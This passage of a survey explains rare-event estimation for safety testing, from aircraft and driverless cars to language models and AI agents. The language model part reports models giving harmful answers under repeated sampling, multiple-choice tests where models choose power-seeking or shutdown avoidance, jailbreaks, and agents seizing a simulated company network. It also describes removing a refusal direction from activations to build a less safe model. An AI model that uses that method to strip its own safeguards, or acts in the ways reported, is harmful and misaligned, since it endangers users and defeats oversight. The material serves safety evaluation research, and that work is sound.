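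Lee and colleagues also consider the last two rows of the table reassuring, because they agree with random simulations in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. The random simulations are better evidence for comparing the two systems, since the number of failures a search finds also depends on how easy they are to find. The individual encounters from the search are more useful than their number. ACAS X issues about half as many alerts as TCAS, partly by waiting longer. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet a second, and the earlier TCAS alert prevented a near collision that ACAS X did not. The developers then have to judge whether such encounters are common enough to justify more alerts in all the others.

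### The failure probability of a complete driving system

For the third task, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested two whole driving systems, including the neural networks that interpret sensor data. Their simulator reproduced about 2 km of the I-80 motorway in California and supplied realistic camera images. One system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and the other also used the camera images. Each drove among five simulated vehicles.

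Those five vehicles were controlled by a neural network trained to imitate drivers recorded on the same road. The team trained several such networks and fitted a normal distribution to 404 of their parameters, so each draw from it gave a slightly different style of driving. They also randomized the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if they kept the same speed and direction, fell below a threshold. The team then used the cross-entropy method to learn a sampling distribution under which the other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster.

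For the system with a camera, the team compared 50,000 plain runs with 50,000 runs from the learned distribution. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

| Threshold (s) | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

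The cross-entropy estimates are mostly more precise, but every one is lower than the plain estimate. At 0.24 seconds the gap is 2.5 standard errors. For the lidar system, three of the four cross-entropy estimates were also below the results of 1.3 million plain runs. The estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and the gaps may be due to chance. But gaps like these would also appear if the learned distribution neglected some kinds of dangerous event, as happened in Arief and colleagues' test cases.

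O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. This comparison leaves out the runs needed to learn the distribution. For the lidar system, learning took 500,000 runs, and the final 100,000 gave a standard error of 8.9 per million at the strictest threshold. Using all 600,000 runs for plain simulation would have given a lower error, about 4.6 per million. The camera system needed only 20,000 runs for learning, so the method probably did save time there. This saving matters more because each camera run took about 15 times as long as a lidar run.

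### Traffic trained to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger reductions in the amount of testing needed. The simulated drivers mostly behave normally, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car. Importance-sampling weights then correct for these changes.

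Training such a network is difficult because most moments in traffic cannot lead to anything dangerous, so they add noise but no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes these moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

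The team measured the saving by the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Simulated road | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

For the 400-metre road, the researchers checked the result against 234 million runs with normal traffic. The crash rate in those runs was 1.58 × 10^−7, or about 37 crashes. With the trained traffic the rate was 3.21 × 10^−3, so the average crash had a weight of about 1 in 20,000. After weighting, the crash rate with trained traffic agreed with the rate in normal traffic within the precision of the test. The researchers also compared four types of crash separately, but 37 reference crashes are too few to check each type well.

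One failed attempt by Feng and colleagues shows why this check was necessary. The network learned only from traffic it controlled. It caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like success, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a set of behaviours that stayed fixed as the network learned. The web-service simulation had the same problem of low estimates when 90% of its events were arrivals.

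They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with those from the simulated normal traffic. They argue that the results also apply to real roads because they built this traffic entirely from recorded driving. The argument is weakest for the moments just before a crash, which are rare in recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues note that simple imitation of recorded drivers works poorly in situations absent from the data. Their own training method lets the simulated driver practise in such situations, but few real examples exist to compare its behaviour with.

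### Sealed components on a ship

Someone testing a ship in simulation may have to treat most of the simulation as a black box. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) connect models of a ship's parts. The models may come from different companies. Each is a compiled file with standard inputs and outputs, so a company can share its model without revealing how it works. A coordinating program passes values between the files at fixed times.

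In their experiment, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning directs several ships to cause a collision with another ship that has a collision-avoidance system. The network sets intermediate points on the ships' routes. The current outputs may not reveal everything that will affect what happens next, so the network has a memory of earlier observations. Its reward favours interception but discourages abrupt changes of course, which would make the encounters unrealistic.

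Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained network works in different encounters and remains effective when they install another version of the collision-avoidance system. Testers could therefore reuse the network after a software update. But a network trained against the old version may miss weaknesses that only the new one has, so finding no collisions after an update would be hard to interpret. They also found that further training improves the network, and training it on the new version would reduce this risk.

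### Behaviour that nobody thought to forbid

All these searches need a definition of failure. In *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, Wehbe and Bak (2025) look for unusual behaviour instead and let an engineer decide whether it is a problem. They describe each run by its sequence of modes, such as the order in which a gearbox changes state, and try to find as many different sequences as possible.

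The method saves runs by assuming that if two inputs produce the same sequence, every input between them does too. If braking at 2 and at 6 metres per second squared gives the same sequence, the method never tries 4. With several inputs, it skips everything inside the smallest convex region containing the inputs that gave the same sequence. The more effective of the two algorithms picks the next input as far as possible from all these regions.

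In a model of a gear sliding into place, this algorithm found 30 different sequences of bounces in an average of 516 runs, compared with 4,358 for random sampling. It was about 6 times faster on average in 16 tests with a moving object, and over 350 times faster in an artificial example built to satisfy the assumption. Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to be strictly true of real systems. If a driving system went through the same modes in clear air and in thick fog, the method would never test the light fog in between.

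### Failures that belong to the simulator

A simulated failure can come from the simulated surroundings or from the way testers measure danger. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. TCAS and ACAS X warn pilots about nearby traffic well before telling them to manoeuvre, which makes such mistakes less likely. The simulated pilots did not respond to these warnings, so real encounters of this kind must be even rarer than the model predicted. Other near collisions occurred because a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction for five seconds before obeying the instruction to manoeuvre. In another, the aircraft started in positions they might never reach in normal flight.

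O'Kelly and colleagues' measure of danger had a similar effect. They calculated time to collision from the centre of the tested car, which is closer to its sides than to its ends. Sideswipes therefore gave lower values than head-on crashes, and the runs ranked most dangerous included many sideswipes. The calculation was correct, but an engineer who used it to set priorities might have worked on less serious crashes first.

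The same simplifications can cause a search to miss failures. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, pilots always obey and sensors have no noise. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that repeated false or unnecessary alerts have led crews to switch TCAS to a mode without manoeuvre instructions, or to standby. It also warns that TCAS cannot verify the source of the radio data it relies on. A search that controls only how the pilots fly before an alert cannot find a collision caused by a switched-off system or a false signal.

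Engineers can detect some artefacts by replaying a simulated failure with a more detailed pilot model, or by asking pilots whether they would fly that way. These checks cannot reveal failures that the simulator is unable to produce, because they need a simulated failure to examine.

### Searches that find nothing

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found no near collision in 82 of them. For those 82, they cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible from the starting situation or the search missed one. Testers also cannot apply the 3/n rule to the runs of a guided search, because the rule requires runs drawn at random from the real distribution.

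Corso and colleagues describe several ways to decide when testing is complete. If testers have a probability model, they can stop once the estimated failure probability is low enough. Otherwise they can measure coverage, for example by the largest gap between the disturbance sequences they have tried. Measuring coverage works for a few inputs but not for long sequences, because trying every combination of ten values per second for fifty seconds would take 10^50 runs.

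Testers can instead measure how much of the range of possible states the runs have reached. This coverage may stay low however long the search continues, because many states may be impossible to reach. One remedy is to stop when further runs no longer increase coverage, although a different search might still reach new states.

### How much the probability depends on the surroundings

The probability of a failure can change greatly with details of the disturbance model that are hard to detect in ordinary data. In the pedestrian example, raising the chance of hurrying in each second from 0.10 to 0.15 doubles the collision probability, from 8% to 16%. The assumption that the seconds are independent can matter far more. Suppose the car hits only people who hurry in all five seconds. If the seconds are independent, the collision probability is 1 in 100,000. But if one pedestrian in ten hurries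 all the way and the others never do, it is 1 in 10, even though people hurry in 10% of all seconds in both cases.

A list of failures is less sensitive to such errors. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the traffic model is inaccurate, although the probabilities are then less useful. An engineer can examine a crash and fix its cause without knowing exactly how often it would happen. But deciding which causes to fix first, and whether the car is safe enough to release, depends on the probabilities.

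### A real car in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues replaced the simulated car with a real one, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, and tested it on two tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a traffic simulator, so the real car could "crash" into them without damage. The simulator followed the car's movements and made the virtual vehicles react to it.

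The estimated crash rate reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one. The researchers calculate that testing in normal traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, and report a speed-up of about 100,000 times. Nobody could run that many tests on a track, so the researchers had no result from unaccelerated testing to compare with, although they had one for the 400-metre simulated road.

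The track tests replaced simulated steering, braking and computing delays with real ones, so errors in modelling these could no longer produce a false crash or hide a real one. They did not test whether the car's sensors would detect another vehicle, because a laser beam cannot bounce off a virtual car. The traffic still followed the simulated drivers' rules, and the study varied only the roads and the other vehicles' movements, not the weather.

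Replaying a simulated crash on a track with soft dummy vehicles would also test the sensors. If the real car hit the dummy under the same conditions, the failure would not be an artefact of the simulated car. The replay would not show how often other drivers create those conditions.

Only records from public roads can test the predicted crash rate. According to Feng and colleagues, the average US driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles. If a simulation predicted the same rate for a driverless car, checking the prediction to within 30% with 90% confidence would take about 30 crashes, which would require about 16 million miles of driving.

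## Experiments on rare outputs of language models

A language model is much easier to test repeatedly than a car. It writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. A tester can therefore give it the same query thousands of times, from the same starting state, and get varying answers. Every test runs the real model, so there is no simulated substitute that could misrepresent it. The queries are artificial, however, and may differ from those that users will send.

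*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, but an evaluation that asks 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly miss it.

### The same query ten thousand times

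In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five models trained to refuse such requests. The requests contained no jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The team first generated one answer to each request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

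| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 5 of the 313 requests when asked once. When each request was repeated 10,000 times, it complied at least once with about 232. The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

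With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the count. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers. All five models tested are fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the percentages may be very different for current commercial models.

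### Forecasting the worst query

Repeated sampling measures a query's elicitation probability p, the probability that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from a much smaller sample of queries.

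They convert each query's elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. They then assume that, among high-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share S of queries with a score above ψ falls along a straight line:

log S = aψ + b.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−ε), with ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β) and constants μ and β. For large x, ε is small and this probability is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of ε is −x/β + μ/β, which is linear in x.

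To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. If Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then S = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) = −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). The slope a is negative. (The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it.)

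Suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−6 for the one-in-100 query and 10^−4 for the one-in-1,000 query. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in n. Extending the line gives the following forecasts.

| Query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
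| One in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| One in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If users send 100,000 such queries once each, the same line implies about a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer. Most of this risk comes from queries other than the worst one, because the others are so numerous. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no individual query is very dangerous.

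The forecast is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would rise from 1.7% to 6%. At 0.003%, it would fall to 0.3%. The method also assumes that p approaches 1 as n grows. If no query could raise a model's probability of harm above, for example, 5%, the method would eventually overestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues suggest that future work could test which of the three extreme-value distributions fits best.

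### How accurate the forecasts were

The largest tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers split these into small evaluation sets and larger "deployment" sets to compare each forecast with the real maximum. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

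To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability that the model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which the model can calculate in a single pass without generating any text.

Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

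Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation. Most of those scores come from ordinary queries, so the baseline can fit them well and still be wrong about the worst ones. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer a method that tends to overestimate, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

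The difference was much larger when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that none or almost none had exceeded in the evaluation. For this test, they used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of 6 to 7 on average, and the baseline forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

The probability of one fixed sentence is only a rough substitute for the probability of harm, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways. The team therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 to each where harmful answers were very rare, and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when it would exceed one half.

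Another experiment examined behaviour that no user had asked for. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model as, for example, a health or sales assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. For questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made that option the more likely choice, the forecasts had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. This improvement was modest, and developers most need forecasts in these cases. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

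### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind require elicitation probabilities for individual queries, and measuring a small probability by plain sampling takes many samples. A tester needs about a million answers to the same query to measure a probability of one in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling can reduce this number if the tester finds another distribution that produces harmful answers more often.

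Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to a simpler problem. They fed random inputs to a model and estimated how often a particular rare token would be its most probable next token. Two of their four methods searched for inputs that made this token more likely, then reweighted the results. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. Only the inputs are random in this problem, because the model always gives the same output for the same input.

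Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and study the variation in the answers. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which they make as follows:

1. They record the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations that is associated with refusing.
2. While the model writes an answer, they remove part of its activation along this direction, so it refuses less often.
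3. They can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, or mix the two models' token probabilities at every step. Both keep the answers closer to those the original model would give.
4. They try different strengths, switching points and mixtures on a tenth of the queries, and use the cross-entropy method to choose one combination for all of them.

The tester then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe model. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.0004, and the less safe model does so with probability 0.4. If the tester switches back to the original model after that word, every answer that begins this way has a weight of 0.0004/0.4, or 0.001. If 250 of 1,000 answers are harmful and all 250 begin with "Sure", the estimate is 250 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 4,000.

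Without the switch, small differences in token probability multiply over the length of an answer. If the altered model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.05^−200, or about 1 in 17,000. Answers with slightly larger or smaller differences per token have very different weights, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. Removing more of the refusal direction produces harmful answers more often but also makes the weights more uneven, so the researchers had to search for a good combination.

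The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 queries.

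The comparison cannot show how accurate the method is for much rarer answers. At a probability of one in 10,000, the reference contains only about one harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which it contained none. They also report some far smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10^−12 for Phi-4, which no practical number of plain samples could confirm. This estimate could be much too low if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original model can give, just as the rare-event methods in earlier sections underestimated the failure probability when they missed one way to fail.

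### Newer methods for rarer answers

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the less safe model by training a copy of the original model to make the rare event more likely. They penalise the copy for moving its token probabilities too far from the original ones, and the penalty becomes stronger when the importance-sampling weights grow too uneven. The method needs no examples of the rare event, but it needs a training signal that is available before the event has occurred. For example, if the rare event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the training could reward the delete command alone.

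The researchers tested the method mainly on whether a given token appears anywhere in a text, because they could calculate the correct answer independently. At each position in an ordinary text, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it writes something else. For each text, adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate of how likely the token is to appear. If the token has a probability of 2 × 10^−11 at each of 50 positions, the estimate from that text is 10^−9. The researchers could use these reference values to check the method's estimates for events as rare as one in a billion.

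For tokens with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, estimates from 128 samples were off by a factor of at most about 16 in 95% of runs. This is much better evidence about very rare events than Angell and colleagues have, but it concerns single words output by small models. Nobody can calculate a reference value in the same way for harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on the meaning of the whole answer.

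Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting. A run is easy to save and restart because the model can continue from the text alone. Their method generates many answers in parallel, pauses at fixed points and sorts the unfinished answers into groups. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, whatever its probability, and each copy carries an equal share of the group's total weight. If 990 unfinished stories are harmless and 10 are turning violent, the 10 violent ones are replaced by 500 copies, each with a fiftieth of the original weight. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but precise only if they separate the answers likely to lead to the rare output from the rest.

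A judge's score early in an answer rarely predicts where the text is heading, so Liu and colleagues group partial answers by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score later. Using a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, they estimated that one opening had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of leading to a toxic story. The best versions of their method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a version that used only the judge's score was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. By the same measure, the reported spread of results for Angell and colleagues' method implies an efficiency of about 0.6 times.

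The evidence on larger models is weaker. The original Llama-3.1-8B model gave harmful answers to a disinformation request 2.6% of the time. With 1,024 samples, the splitting method estimated this rate at 2.2%, give or take 0.5 percentage points, which is about as precise as plain sampling. Angell and colleagues' method estimated 1.8%. Importance sampling is meant to make the rare output more common, but in these runs their method produced harmful answers in only 2.3% of its samples, no more often than the original model. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how well their method can perform.

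Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for one story opening and reused the old samples. The true probability under the new definition was 2.9 in 10,000. Splitting with internal activations still gave about the right value, but Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 in 10,000, because it had concentrated its samples on the most toxic stories.

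*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for estimating and exploring rare outputs. Its sampling method repeatedly changes part of a text and tends to keep changes that bring the text closer to the rare event. Yang and colleagues report that this method found no examples of the events they studied with probabilities below about 10^−5. Small changes to a text may never lead to a very different text in which the event occurs.

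### What an outside evaluator can use

The most efficient methods require access that a model's developer has but an outside evaluator may not.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | Answers |
| Forecasts from sampled answers (Jones and colleagues) | Answers |
| Splitting by the judge's score (Liu and colleagues) | Answers, and the ability to continue a partial answer |
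| Forecasts from a fixed sentence (Jones and colleagues) | Probabilities of the tokens in a sentence chosen by the tester |
| Splitting by internal activations (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton; Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Weights |

Anyone can use all of these methods on open models. If a company provides only answers, an outside evaluator can use only plain sampling, forecasts based on it, and possibly splitting by the judge's score. Liu and colleagues found such splitting competitive with importance sampling on harmful requests, but it did badly on the story opening. They suggest grouping unfinished answers with a separate open text model, but have not tested this. Angell and colleagues suggest developing versions of importance sampling that need only output probabilities and the ability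 to supply the beginning of an answer. A company could then allow more efficient testing without sharing its weights.

Forecasts from answers alone have extra error because a small number of answers gives a noisy measurement of each elicitation probability. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator draws 100 answers to each. About 18 queries will produce four or more harmful answers by chance. The ten highest measured values will then all be at least 4%, and a line through them will predict still higher values for larger numbers of queries, although every query's true probability is 1%. Drawing fresh answers to the ten highest queries before fitting the line would correct most of this error. It would also fit with Jones and colleagues' suggestion to save samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the highest.

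### The same queries in the test and after release

An estimate for one fixed query holds no matter who sends it, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. A forecast about untested queries requires the further assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets at random from the same 100,000 queries. Their results are good evidence that one can extrapolate to up to about a thousand times as many queries of the same kind. They did not test extrapolation to other kinds of queries, or to the billions that a widely used model receives.

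Angell and colleagues make the same assumption. If a share F of test queries has an elicitation probability of at most τ, they predict that at least one of n new queries will exceed τ with probability 1 − F^n. If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. If no test query exceeds τ, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n, whereas the line Jones and colleagues use still gives a forecast.

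Angell and colleagues tested their prediction on 309 of the harmful requests, each reworded in 25 ways by another language model. They used 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the worst of the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the versions at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is an easier test than new requests would be.

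The same experiment shows that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% when the question was reworded without any attempt to trick the model. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. The highest elicitation probabilities could therefore change a great deal if users phrase their requests differently from the testers, even if the topics stay the same.

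A forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same but contains a rare kind of query that the test missed. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time, and the others follow the line in the worked example. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such jailbreak. If it contains none, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 1.7%, but about ten of those queries will use the jailbreak and about five will get a harmful answer. The web service that slows down only in long queues has the same problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

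People trying to misuse a model worsen the problem by looking for such jailbreaks and sharing the ones that work. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, then repeating the forecast with the queries that users actually send. Repeated forecasts could detect a gradual rise in risk before the first serious failure, but they would begin only after the developer had decided to release the model.

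## Experiments with AI agents in simulated surroundings

A tester can safely collect ten thousand answers from a language model because an answer is only text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. The model requests an action, a tool carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing its next action. A live test of whether an agent would delete a customer's database could destroy real data. Testers therefore run the real agent in simulated surroundings, as Meyer and colleagues ran real diagnostic software against simulated laboratories.

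### Scripts and copies

The easiest way to build the surroundings is to write down in advance what each tool will return. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *AgentCE-Bench*, where agents fill gaps in timetables, shopping lists and travel plans, and fixed files supply the result of every tool call. They chose this design partly for speed. They found that interaction with the environment took 34% of the evaluation time in WebArena, which uses simulated websites, and 41% in TAU2-Bench, where a language model plays the customer. But a script has no reply for an action its author did not foresee, so this method works best for narrow tasks.

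A tester can instead give the agent real software on an isolated machine, called a sandbox. The files and programs then respond much as they would in use, even to actions nobody foresaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the network of a fictional company this way. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

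The network ran real software, but unlike a real company's network, it had no security staff, no real users and no cloud services. AISI turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly on nested virtual machines, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Several of these differences made the attack easier, so the perfect success rate probably overstates how often the same models would succeed against a well-defended company. The difference between the models is more reliable because they all attacked the same network.

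Testers often want to restart an agent halfway through a task, for example to use splitting, which requires restoring its surroundings exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) checked whether restored copies of AgentCE-Bench behave like the original. They used a fixed program in place of the agent, and tools that failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. The saved copies matched the original in every recorded detail, but 9 of 24 restored runs diverged from the original run at the 5% failure rate, and 20 of 24 did at the 20% rate.

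The saved state left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. The copies still agreed with one another every time, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position too, all 24 runs matched. The final score never changed in this experiment, so the fault may matter little for success rates. Nobody has measured whether it changes what a language model does.

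### Language models that play the tools

Some tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks, are laborious to copy. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate them. Their system, ToolEmu, gives GPT-4 a description of the tool, the agent's request and the earlier requests and results, and GPT-4 writes a result that the tool might plausibly return. Testers can add a tool just by describing it. In an adversarial version, ToolEmu also gives GPT-4 the risk being tested, and GPT-4 invents circumstances in which the agent is more likely to cause harm. After each run, GPT-4 reviews the record in a separate step and judges whether the agent did something dangerous.

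The team used 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid real-world failures. In the others, GPT-4 had either generated an unrealistic tool result or evaluated the agent incorrectly. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases according to the automatic judge. If 68.8% of those failures were valid, the corrected rate would be about 16%, although this leaves out any failures the judge missed. The team also tried to reproduce seven serious failures on a real command-line terminal and succeeded with six.

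These checks are good evidence about false alarms, but much weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour that never appeared because GPT-4 did not invent the circumstances that would have led to it. A simulated tool can also give inconsistent results. The language model has to infer a file system's contents from the text of the run, rather than read them from storage, so it may list a file that the agent deleted forty steps earlier.

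Newer systems use language models for more of the testing. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an "auditor" model simulates both the user and the tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another model scores the transcripts. The 68.8% figure does not apply to such systems, because both the simulated tools and the agents under test have changed. Better models should simulate tools more convincingly, but newer agents are also better at noticing flaws in the simulation.

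### Simulated users compared with people

Many tasks also need a user who answers the agent's questions. In τ-bench, the predecessor of TAU2-Bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer from a written brief. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers in the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with human customers, the simulated ones made the agent look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

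Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 language models in the role of the customer. The simulated customers cooperated too readily, wrote too much alike and were seldom vague or frustrated. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

The two studies disagree about difficult tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made the agent look worse. The size and even the direction of the error seem to depend on the task, the people and the language model, so a tester can't correct it with a single factor, as the ATLAS engineers did when they multiplied their buffer estimates by 1.5.

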